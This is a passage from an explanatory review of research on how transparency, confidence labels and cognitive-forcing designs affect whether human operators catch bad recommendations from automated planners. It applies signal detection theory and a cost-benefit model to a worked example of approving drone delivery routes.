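Within each of the two convoy experiments, everyone saw the same map and icons, and only RoboLeader's text changed. The results are therefore evidence about how short written reasons affect operators who also have a map and a second source of information. Neither experiment tested whether colouring a route by risk helps people reject it. A red segment might draw attention to a danger as a written reason does, but it would not name the danger, so the operator would not know which of the commander's messages to check.

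An earlier study from the same laboratory did use colours. In *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning*, Wright, Boyce and colleagues (2015) asked people to guide a team of soldiers through a city. At each stop, people chose among three route segments, coloured by difficulty on the map. Some people saw only the colours, others also saw figures and a bar graph of the energy each segment would use, and a third group saw all of this plus predictions.

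People decided fastest with the colours alone. Those with the most information disagreed about which source was best, and many preferred sources that were unsuitable for the mission. But the study had no wrong proposal for them to reject, so the fast decisions may have been efficient or just less careful.

Researchers could test risk colours by asking people to accept or decline coloured routes. Jose and colleagues similarly asked marine officers to judge avoidance manoeuvres, but in this test the researchers would decide beforehand which routes are wrong.

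## Telling good plans from bad, and agreeing more often

When people accept fewer bad plans, they may have become better at telling good plans from bad, or just less willing to agree, as seemed to happen in the second convoy experiment. Signal detection theory measures the two separately, using H, the share of good plans a person accepts, and F, the share of bad plans they accept.

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

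Sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime") and bias is c. The function z converts a share to a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who accepts good and bad plans equally often has a d′ of 0. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting plans, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting them.

### The same ten bad routes

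Suppose the delivery operator checks 100 drone routes, 75 good and 25 bad. Without an explanation, the operator accepts 80% of the good routes and 40% of the bad ones. The table compares this with the results for three hypothetical explanations.

| | Good routes accepted, of 75 | Bad routes accepted, of 25 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 60 | 10 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| **Helps the operator recognise good routes** | 69 | 10 | 1.66 | −0.58 |
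| **Helps the operator recognise bad routes** | 60 | 5 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| **Mostly persuades the operator to agree** | 69 | 16 | 1.05 | −0.88 |

A higher d′ doesn't show that people catch more bad plans. The explanation that helps with good routes raises the number of correct decisions from 75 to 84 and increases d′ by half, but ten bad routes are still approved. The clinic receives nine more deliveries, but a company that added the explanation to prevent crashes has gained nothing. An explanation that helps with bad routes produces almost the same d′ and halves the number of bad routes approved.

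A more negative c doesn't prove that people have become careless, either. In signal detection theory, each plan gives the operator an impression of its quality, and the operator accepts every plan above some cut-off. The value of c is how far that cut-off lies above the midpoint between the average impressions of good and bad plans. If an explanation makes good plans look better and leaves bad ones looking the same, the midpoint rises and c becomes more negative, even though the cut-off hasn't moved. H and F can't distinguish this from a case where bad plans look worse to the operator, but the operator has also relaxed the cut-off just enough to accept as many of them as before.

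Some bias towards agreeing is sensible when most plans are good. The value of c that minimises the total cost of errors is

$$c_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\left(\frac{\text{bad plans} \times \text{cost of accepting one}}{\text{good plans} \times \text{cost of rejecting one}}\right)$$

If accepting a bad route and rejecting a good one are equally bad, the best c for the operator with a d′ of 1.66 is about −0.66, close to the actual −0.58. If accepting a bad route is ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, the best c is about +0.73, and the operator should lean towards rejecting.

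### Choosing a vehicle for a mission

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) found much the same pattern as in the invented case. They showed 131 undergraduates a map with two unmanned vehicles and a line from each to a search area. The students had 25 seconds to choose the better vehicle, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. The importance of each measure changed from mission to mission. Symbols on the map marked conditions such as rain, which affected a vehicle only if they lay on its path.

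A program called the Recommender proposed one of the vehicles, and the students either accepted it or chose the other. A quarter of its recommendations were wrong, because it had missed a symbol, miscalculated the effect of one, or both. Each student judged 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a detailed one. The basic display showed the importance the Recommender assigned to each measure. The detailed display added bar graphs showing which symbols the Recommender had used, how much it had added or subtracted for each, and the resulting scores.

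| | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| **Good recommendations accepted** | 86% | 91% |
| **Bad recommendations rejected** | 72% | 73% |
| **Sensitivity (d′)** | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| **Bias (c)** | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| **Time for a correct decision** | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| **Trust rating (1–5)** | 2.41 | 2.60 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one for bad recommendations. (One of Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's summary tables swaps the two acceptance rates, but their detailed results and tests agree with the order here.) In 100 missions, the detailed display led students to accept about four more of the 75 good recommendations. They accepted about seven of the 25 bad ones with either display.

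The students' greater readiness to agree probably helped their scores. If both kinds of error were equally bad, the best values of c would have been about −0.6 with the basic display and −0.5 with the detailed one, so the detailed display brought the students closer to the best value. An operator whose mistakes could cause a crash should not aim for the same value.

The detailed display didn't help students reject more bad recommendations, which is surprising because it made the Recommender's errors visible. If the Recommender had missed a patch of rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the graph, so a student could find the error by comparing the two.

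In a tenth of the missions with a good recommendation, the Recommender made an error too small to change the right choice, so students had to find errors and also work out whether they mattered. The faster decisions suggest that some students read the answer from the graph without comparing it with the map, but the experiment didn't record where they looked.

Bad advice may also have led some students away from an answer they would otherwise have found. In practice missions without the Recommender, they chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time, compared with 72 or 73% when the Recommender was wrong. The comparison is rough because there were only 20 practice missions and they all came first.

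### Six experiments together

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) ran two more experiments on the same kind of task, with 73 and 88 students, and combined the results with those of four earlier ones. On average, detailed displays raised correct acceptances, sensitivity, speed and trust, and reduced workload. They also made people more inclined to agree, and did not improve correct rejections.

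The two new experiments were less encouraging by themselves. In the first, detailed displays raised the acceptance of good recommendations from 88% to 92%, but sensitivity did not change significantly. In the second, the overall test for sensitivity narrowly missed significance. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that the first experiment weakened the benefit by mixing basic and detailed displays at random, which gave students little chance to develop a routine. That experiment also let students study the hazards for six seconds before the advice appeared.

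Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that more transparency reduced both correct rejections and sensitivity in an earlier experiment, *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues, 2021). The combined analysis seems to omit this experiment, since sensitivity rose in all four of the earlier experiments it covers. Its average may therefore make detailed displays look somewhat better than the full record does.

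If people agree too readily with recommendations, designers could show them only the information. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students, who chose vehicles both with and without recommendations. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time. Students chose the right vehicle in 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without.

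Students who saw graphs also had to say whether the information in them was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one, a small but statistically significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues take this as a sign that people examine information more closely without a recommendation. But students still made fewer correct choices overall when the recommendation was removed. The extra information also improved choices significantly only when it came with a recommendation.

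### When the system states its confidence

Flagging doubtful recommendations seems likely to help people catch bad ones. In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident" in each recommendation. The researchers had told them that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate.

| In 100 missions | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
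|---|---|---|
| **Good recommendations** | 30 | 45 |
| **Bad recommendations** | 20 | 5 |
| **Good recommendations accepted** | 87% | 91% |
| **Bad recommendations rejected** | 74% | 64% |
| **Sensitivity (d′)** | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| **Bias (c)** | −0.23 | −0.53 |

The students clearly used the labels. They agreed more readily, decided faster and reported less workload when recommendations were marked "highly confident". But the labels did not significantly change how well they told good recommendations from bad within either group of missions. They accepted about five of the 20 bad recommendations marked "somewhat confident" and about two of the five marked "highly confident", or about seven in total, the same as the students who saw no labels. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found no overall difference on any measure between students with labels and those without.

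Confidence information worked better for pilots deciding how to handle in-flight icing. In *Supporting trust calibration and the effective use of decision aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave some pilots a continually updated graph of an advice system's confidence. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that these pilots were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability.

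The results may differ because low confidence meant different things in the two experiments. In the pilots' experiment, the system was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low. A pilot could therefore reject all low-confidence advice and be right three times out of four. Some pilots reported doing this, although it meant also rejecting the low-confidence advice that was right. A student who rejected every "somewhat confident" recommendation would have been wrong 60% of the time.

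Other results are mixed too. Bartlett and McCarley (2017, 2019) found no benefit from several kinds of confidence rating when people judged whether a picture had more blue or more orange dots. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) found a benefit from alarms with several levels, such as "potentially too high" and "too high". Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out that people in the alarm experiments were doing a second task at the same time. Someone with little time to check may depend more on a signal that shows when checking is worthwhile.

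Displays can also mark uncertainty in individual pieces of information. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment with a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. People understood the robot's reasons and predicted its next state better when the display included its forecasts. Adding marks for uncertain information brought no further improvement. Participants had to keep track of the robot while watching for threats, so the experiment doesn't show whether the marks would help someone reject a bad plan.

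A planner may report high confidence in a route only because a hazard is missing from its map. Such errors could be especially hard to catch, since the students rejected the smallest share of bad recommendations when the Recommender's confidence was high.

### More reliable planners and costlier mistakes

People may have good reason to check less when a planner is usually right. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) varied the Recommender's reliability and the amount of detail on the display. The Recommender gave accurate information and the right advice in 65% of missions for half of the 193 participants, and in 90% for the other half. All participants could see its final scores, and half could also see how it had calculated them.

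Seeing the calculations helped people judge good recommendations. They both accepted the good recommendation and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate 94% of the time, compared with 88% when they saw only the scores. They also made correct decisions faster, in 13.5 seconds instead of 18. A less reliable Recommender led people to make more mistakes with good recommendations when they saw only the scores, but not when they also saw the calculations.

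Overall, though, seeing the calculations did not lead people to reject more bad recommendations. Among people who saw them, those with the less reliable Recommender rejected 76% of its bad recommendations, compared with 65% for those with the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the calculations less closely when the Recommender was nearly always right.

This evidence is fairly weak. The effect of reliability did not differ significantly between the two displays, and people with the more reliable Recommender saw at most 12 bad recommendations each. The 76% and 65% come from people with the same display, so comparing them shows a possible effect of reliability, not of transparency. However, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft later described the result as transparency improving correct rejections when reliability was low.

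A more reliable planner can be safer even if people check its routes less carefully, because it produces fewer bad ones. Suppose one planner produces 35 bad routes in 100 and the operator accepts 24% of them, while another produces 10 in 100 and the operator accepts 35% of them. About eight bad routes get through with the first planner and between three and four with the second.

A single reliability figure also doesn't show which mistakes a planner tends to make. A planner that misses obstacles and one that avoids imaginary ones could be right equally often, but only the first would fly a drone into a crane. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) uses a simulated drone collision-avoidance task to examine how an aid's tendency towards one kind of error affects trust and reliance.

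People may check more carefully when a mistake has worse consequences. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) used money to make some vehicle choices riskier than others. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, but each check cost them money. For high-risk decisions, they checked more often, rejected more of the bad advice and reported a higher workload.

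With more transparency, people used the calculator less and no longer spent extra time on high-risk decisions, but their decisions were no more accurate. They seem to have relied on the display instead of checking. This saved effort without an overall loss of accuracy, so it was a reasonable choice in that task. It would be more dangerous where the display repeats an error in the planner's map.

The first of the two 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues did not replicate the effect of risk. They reduced participants' bonus more for mistakes on high-risk missions, but this changed neither accuracy nor decision time. They doubt that participants simply ignored the risk, because the earlier experiment had used the same kind of incentive.

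### Where transparency did help people reject bad advice

Results from US Army research were more favourable. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent gave them a first and second choice of plan. Everyone completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight. Performance and trust rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not.

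Overall performance can rise solely because people accept more good plans, as it did in the vehicle-choice experiments. But *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a research review, describes an experiment in which greater transparency improved both correct acceptances and correct rejections. In a similar later experiment, people responded correctly to a higher share of proposed plans. Together with the benefit of short reasons in the first convoy experiment, these results show that transparency can help people catch errors.

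One likely explanation is that operators could compare the software's reasons with something they already knew, as in the convoy experiment. Mercado and colleagues used outside information, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report, to make the agent wrong.

The Recommender's errors took more work to find. A student had to check which symbols lay on each path, compare them with the graph, redo the addition and decide whether the error changed the result. The detailed display listed the Recommender's figures but did not mark where they differed from the map. Software with both sets of data could highlight the differences.

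This explanation remains a guess, because no experiment has changed only the source of the error. The studies also differed in length and in who ran them. Mercado and colleagues used 24 missions, while the students in the 2024 experiment judged 200 and may have got bored or settled into a routine. Jessie Chen worked on both the convoy research and the 2016 study, while Shayne Loft of the University of Western Australia worked on all of the vehicle-choice experiments with weaker results for correct rejections. A team independent of both groups could test both kinds of error in one task.

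### Short experiments with frequent errors

Most participants in the vehicle-choice experiments were students of about 20 who had learned the task that day. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that studies with experts, including ones on ship navigation and nuclear power plants, have generally found that transparency improves performance. But those experts were often supervising a system as it ran, rather than accepting or rejecting one proposal at a time.

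After every mission, the students also learned whether the Recommender and their own choice had been right. A delivery operator who rejects a good route may never find out, so it is much harder for the operator to learn when the planner tends to fail. Many operators also have to do several things at once. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, detailed displays did not make up for the harm done by time pressure or a second task.

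The largest difference between the vehicle-choice experiments described here and real use is how often the advice is wrong. In the experiments, errors were common enough to keep people alert, and the researchers had warned everyone to expect them. A planner that a company would deploy should make far fewer errors.

Suppose only one route in 1,000 is bad, and the operator still accepts 92% of good routes and 40% of bad ones. The operator would reject about 133 good routes for every bad one caught. No delivery company would tolerate that for long, and the operator would soon learn to agree more readily. c would then become more negative, so the operator would accept a larger share of bad routes even if d′ stayed the same. Researchers can't easily measure the increase, because showing people just 50 bad routes at that rate would take 50,000 checks.

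## What makes an operator check a route

An operator who approves a route without checking it may be careless, or may have judged that the check isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that whenever people work with an AI system, they weigh the effort of checking its advice against what they stand to gain, often without being aware of it. If the effort is greater, they agree without checking.

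### The price of a check

In its simplest form, the rule is that a person checks when

$$\text{error rate} \times \text{chance of spotting an error} \times \text{loss avoided} > \text{effort}$$

Suppose 5% of a planner's routes are wrong, a check reveals 60% of the errors, and flying a wrong route is as bad as spending 100 units of effort. The check is then worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 units of effort. The operator will make a check that takes 2 units but skip one that takes 4. The table shows what happens when one of these invented figures changes.

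| | Value of a check | Check costing 2 | Check costing 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting case** | 3 | Made | Skipped |
| **Errors are easier to spot (90%)** | 4.5 | Made | Made |
| **Planner is more reliable (2.5% wrong)** | 1.5 | Skipped | Skipped |
| **Operator bears only a fifth of the loss** | 0.6 | Skipped | Skipped |

Improving the planner can therefore make flights more dangerous. In the starting case, the operator does the easier check and catches three of the five bad routes in every hundred, so two get through. With the better planner, the operator stops checking, and all 2.5 bad routes in every hundred get through. A planner that was wrong only 1% of the time would be safer than either, even if the operator never checked.

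By the operator's own accounting, it makes sense to stop checking routes, because the combined loss from crashes and effort falls from 4 to 2.5 per route. But people who live under the flight path are worse off, because they are exposed to the crashes and gain nothing from the saved effort.

Real operators don't know these figures. If nobody tells them when an approved route turns out badly, they may come to believe the planner is never wrong. The rule also leaves out the loss from rejecting a good route by mistake, and that risk gives operators less reason to check if they aren't confident of judging correctly.

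### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people recruited online. Each person saw a maze with four possible exits and had to say which one could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests.

Some people saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path, either as a highlighted line through the maze or as written directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. The researchers counted how often people accepted wrong suggestions.

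| | People whose data the study used | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1** | 340 | Highlighted path or no path, in mazes of three sizes | The path reduced wrong acceptances only in the largest mazes |
| **Study 2** | 340 (170 new) | Highlighted path or written directions | Fewer wrong acceptances with the highlighted path in medium and large mazes |
| **Study 3** | 286 (31 new) | Paths that made the error more or less obvious | No wrong acceptances when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
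| **Study 4** | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer | Fewer wrong acceptances with the larger bonus |
| **Study 5** | 76 | How much pay people would give up for an explanation | More for a highlighted path than for written directions, and more in harder mazes |

The smallest mazes measured 10 by 10 squares and the largest 50 by 50. In a small maze, people could find the exit about as easily as they could check the AI's path, so the path saved them little work. In a large maze, following the path was much easier than searching for the exit.

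The written directions described the same path as the highlighted line, but people who read them accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who saw no explanation. To find the error, they had to trace the directions through the maze step by step. An explanation can contain all the information needed to catch an error and still not help, because using it takes too much work.

Someone who never decided to check might still notice a line that runs through a wall. The results for highlighted paths can't rule this out, but the bonus study supports the idea that people choose whether to check. Each person in that study saw the same kind of display throughout, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more.

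The result with the blue path comes from only 15 people. It also has little practical use for route planning, because software that can detect when its route crosses a wall should not propose that route. The maze task also differed from checking real routes. Little was at stake, some participants enjoyed the puzzles, and every wrong suggestion contained a visible error, whereas a drone route through a crane that is missing from the map would show no error.

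### What a drawn route can prove

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The paper uses this to explain why a highlighted path helps when so many other explanations have not. Most explanations in the experiments it reviewed showed which words or figures had influenced the AI, and these can look sensible even when the answer is wrong.

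Fok and Weld's review lists 29 results from studies of people making decisions with AI advice. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. The person and the AI also did better together in three of the other 24 results, but in those three the AI's answer and a confidence score were enough without an explanation. Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, and one of the five is the maze research, so the pattern is not independent support for their argument.

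Finding a path through a maze can take a long search, but checking one takes only as long as tracing it. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove the exit wrong, because another path might lead to it.

Fok and Weld then consider a maze with three reachable exits, where the AI says which is nearest. They expect that drawing only the path to that exit would not help much, because the person would still have to find the paths to the other two. Drawing the shortest path to each of the three should help. They did not test this, and the person would still have to trust that each line was the shortest way to its exit.

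A drone operator faces the same difficulty. The operator can see at once from a line on the map whether the route enters a marked no-fly zone, but not whether it is the safest route, because that depends on every other route. Comparing it with more dangerous routes, however many, doesn't prove that it is the safest, because a safer one could still exist.

The software could instead present smaller claims that the operator can check. For example, it could display that the route crosses the rail yard at a height of 40 metres and that the data on the yard are a month old. The operator can compare the height with an independent source, such as the yard's crane notices.

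### Large mazes and unclear answers

In the maze studies, explanations helped most with the hardest problems. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found the reverse in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI model suggested an answer, and 97 of the participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against that answer.

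Zhang and colleagues measured the difficulty of a biography by how much people disagreed about it without the AI:

$$\text{difficulty} = 1 - \frac{\text{share choosing the most popular answer} - 0.2}{0.8}$$

The score is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. The test used 14 biographies that the AI had got wrong, and their scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.66. By the formula, 92% of people agreed on the easiest one and 47% on the hardest.

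The highlights helped people reject wrong advice on easy biographies. This benefit shrank and then disappeared as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights may have made people accept wrong advice more often.

The two sets of results are consistent because "hard" meant different things in each. A large maze takes more work, but it has one clear answer, which a drawn path helps people verify. A biography that could describe either a physician or a surgeon takes no longer to read than any other, and more work may not settle which one it describes. Highlighting "patients" doesn't help, because both physicians and surgeons have patients.

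A route can be hard to check because there is a lot to trace or because the right choice is unclear. On a 20-kilometre flight with hundreds of marked obstacles, a display that marks each crossing saves the operator a lot of tracing. When the choice is between a short flight over a school and a longer one over a motorway, the planner's reasons may sound convincing, but they can't settle how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. A company rule about schools would probably help the operator more than another explanation.

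Experience with the system may not solve the problem. Zhang concluded in a later thesis that people are especially likely to rely too much on AI advice when decisions are hard and after using the AI repeatedly. An operator who approves routes every day uses the AI repeatedly and quite often faces hard decisions.

### Leaving part of the explanation out

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes it harder to agree without thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists or must name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

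*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested whether an incomplete explanation has this effect. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in which each link had a length or cost. They received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar with the same three levels of explanation.

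People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and did better still with a full one. Leaving out part of an explanation may encourage people to think, but it also removes information that would have made the check easier. Fok and Weld had suggested that showing 90% of a maze path might save enough work to be useful, which fits the advantage of a partial explanation over none. But the results don't support hiding some of a route's risk figures in the hope that operators will work them out.

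The shortest-path task is closer to route checking than the mazes were, because people had to judge whether a path was the best, not just whether it was possible. But a drone operator would also have to judge whether the costs on the map were right.

### Choosing a route before seeing the planner's

Software can also ask operators for their own choice before it shows them the planner's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs with two ordinary kinds of explanation in an experiment with 199 people. In one forcing design, people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. Overall, people accepted wrong advice less often with the forcing designs, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most with this. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

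Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that these designs also made people less likely to follow correct advice. Part of the effect may therefore have been that people were more reluctant to agree, as in the convoy experiment that put icons on both routes.

In a larger and more recent experiment, however, predicting first made people more likely to accept an AI system's mistakes. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 300 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. The AI gave its own prediction for each of 15 students and was wrong about four of them. Some participants saw the AI's prediction straight away, while others had to make their own first. In this task, those who predicted first accepted more of the wrong predictions.

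One possible reason is that people who had made a first choice still had little basis for deciding who was wrong when they disagreed with the AI. Volunteers in an earlier trial had predicted correctly 70% of the time, about as often as the AI (73%), and nobody told participants during the experiment whether they were right. Spillner and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had made their own diagnosis first. Specialists may have firmer grounds for keeping their first answer.

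Forcing designs have failed elsewhere too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs did not reduce the influence of AI advice on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

The explanation shown after the first choice also matters. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some people chose first and then read why the AI's answer was better than theirs. They accepted about as much wrong advice as people who read an ordinary explanation without choosing first. The researchers suspect that evidence against a person's own answer is especially persuasive and so cancelled the benefit of choosing first.

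This could be a problem for software that asks operators to draw a route and then explains why it is worse than the planner's. Suppose the delivery operator draws a straight line over the market and reads that the planner's route avoids the crowd. The operator may then accept the planner's route without checking the rail yard, where the crane is.

The case for having operators choose a route first is therefore weaker than designers might expect from the flight-planning evidence on early suggestions. Choosing first may help operators who know the area well, but for others it could just add a step.

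### Telling people to look more carefully

A message such as "Please check this route carefully" doesn't make the check easier or an error more visible. According to the cost-benefit account, it can work only if it changes the operator's view of how likely an error is or how much harm it would do.

A message that appears on every route doesn't help the operator tell which routes are more likely to be wrong. Suppose it appears only on routes over ground with old data, and 20% of those routes are wrong. In the invented example, checking one of them is then worth 12 instead of 3. That is more than the effort of checking, which is set at 4, so the check is worth making. The message should also name the stretch with the old data, so that the check takes less effort. These are inferences from the account, and the experiments with confidence labels show that people don't always catch more errors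 when a system flags its doubtful advice.

Software could also send the message when an operator seems to trust the planner too much, but it would need a way to detect this. Asking operators how much they trust the planner is unlikely to be enough, because Spillner and colleagues found only a weak correlation between people's trust ratings and how often they followed the AI. Very fast approvals might be a better sign, although some routes are simple enough to approve quickly.

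Operators also need to find out when they were wrong. In both the maze and the university experiments, participants received no feedback during the main test. A company could add known bad routes to the queue, stop any that the operator approves, and explain the error afterwards. If the planner produces one bad route in 1,000, adding 20 more would make bad routes about 21 times as common, so checking would reveal an error more often. But operators might learn to spot the planted errors, such as a route through a marked power line, and still miss a crane that isn't on the map. None of the studies in this section tested adding known bad routes.

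### Letting operators choose the detail

Designers can also let operators choose how much information to display. But opening a panel takes effort, just as pressing a "Why?" button does, so people will tend to do it only when they already suspect something.

Experienced users do make use of choice. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents a display for supervising drones that inspect buildings. The pilot wears a headset and sees a miniature 3D model of the area, with layers for the drones' planned stops, the boundaries around the buildings and the surfaces already scanned. Six pilots, five of them licensed, tried it in simulation.

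Most of the pilots kept every layer on. One switched off the scanned surfaces to reduce clutter, and another found them easy to confuse with the planned stops. Two pilots kept rearranging the panels as they worked. The study shows that pilots want different displays, but it does not show that those who chose their own layers noticed more problems.

A sensible compromise would be to show by default the information that most often reveals an error, such as hazards on the route and the age of the data, and to show the search tree only when the operator clicks a button.

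### Five, ten and fifteen drones

For an operator who supervises several drones, checking one closely also means not watching the others. Xu and colleagues had each pilot supervise 5, 10 and 15 drones in separate seven-minute missions. A pilot who divided the time equally would have had 84 seconds per drone with five drones, 42 with ten and 28 with fifteen.

The researchers paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked questions. Some were about the drones, such as how many had stopped and why. Others were about progress, such as which building the drones would finish next.

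| Averages for six pilots | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Awareness of the drones' status and safety (0–1)** | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| **Awareness of the mission's progress (0–1)** | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| **Workload (1–10)** | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| **Inspection points covered per drone** | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Awareness of the drones' safety fell sharply between five and ten drones and then hardly changed. Awareness of the mission fell only slightly, and the score for one part of it, knowing which buildings had drones working on them, rose from 0.65 to 0.80. That question may have become easier, because with 15 drones and only five buildings, "all of them" is more likely to be correct.

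Another possible reason for the fall in points covered per drone is that some drones were running out of nearby points to cover. Fifteen drones covered about 480 of the 532 points on the site.

The exact figures are uncertain because the study had only six pilots. GPS failures also became more frequent as the fleet grew, so the pilots had more problems to deal with as well as more drones to watch. That is realistic, but the study can't separate the two effects. The pilots were cautious, and one said that five drones would be comfortable, ten would be pushing it, and 15 were only for the simulator.

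The pilots also worked differently as the fleet grew. One adjusted routes to finish the smaller buildings first when flying five drones, but with a large fleet the same pilot concentrated on keeping the drones safe and took over only when the autopilot couldn't solve a problem. This saves effort, but a drone that follows a bad route without triggering an alert may get no attention.

Several pilots wanted more planning before take-off, including a chance to plan the drones' paths. That would move some checking to a time when pilots have no other drones to watch. FleetScape did not test whether pilots could reject a bad route, either before take-off or during flight.

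### A procedure for checking one drone route

The following procedure is for an operator who must approve a single route before take-off. Researchers have tested some of its steps separately, but none of the studies here tested the whole sequence.

| Step | What the operator does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Looks at the start, the destination and the known hazards, and picks a rough route before seeing the planner's | Tested on other decisions, with conflicting results |
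| **2** | Traces the planner's route and looks for marked hazards and no-fly zones | Tested in mazes, where a drawn path helped with large ones; inferred for drones |
| **3** | Reads the planner's short reason and compares it with an up-to-date outside source | Short reasons tested with convoys, where they helped in one experiment out of two; inferred for drones |
| **4** | Checks the age of the data under the riskiest stretch | Inferred |
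| **5** | Compares the route's total risk with that of a serious alternative that avoids this stretch | Inferred, partly from Fok and Weld's untested prediction |
| **6** | After a rejection, repeats steps 2 to 5 on the replacement route | Inferred |

The operator might expect a straight flight to the clinic, then see the planned route bend north over the rail yard. The operator traces the line and finds no marked hazard. The planner correctly explains that the bend avoids a crowd at the market, but the data on the yard are a month old, and the yard's latest notice lists a crane that arrived on Tuesday. The operator rejects the route and asks for one that avoids both the yard and the market. Step 6 then guards against approving a replacement that crosses a power line.

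Few people could do all this in thirty seconds. Software can do most of step 2 by listing every marked hazard near the route, and it can print the age of the data beside each stretch. It can also open the yard's notices when the route crosses the yard, so the operator only has to read them. If time is still short, step 1 is the one to drop, because the evidence for it conflicts and it takes the most thought. The drone is still on the ground, so an operator who can't tell whether the crane is in the way can hold the flight and phone the yard.
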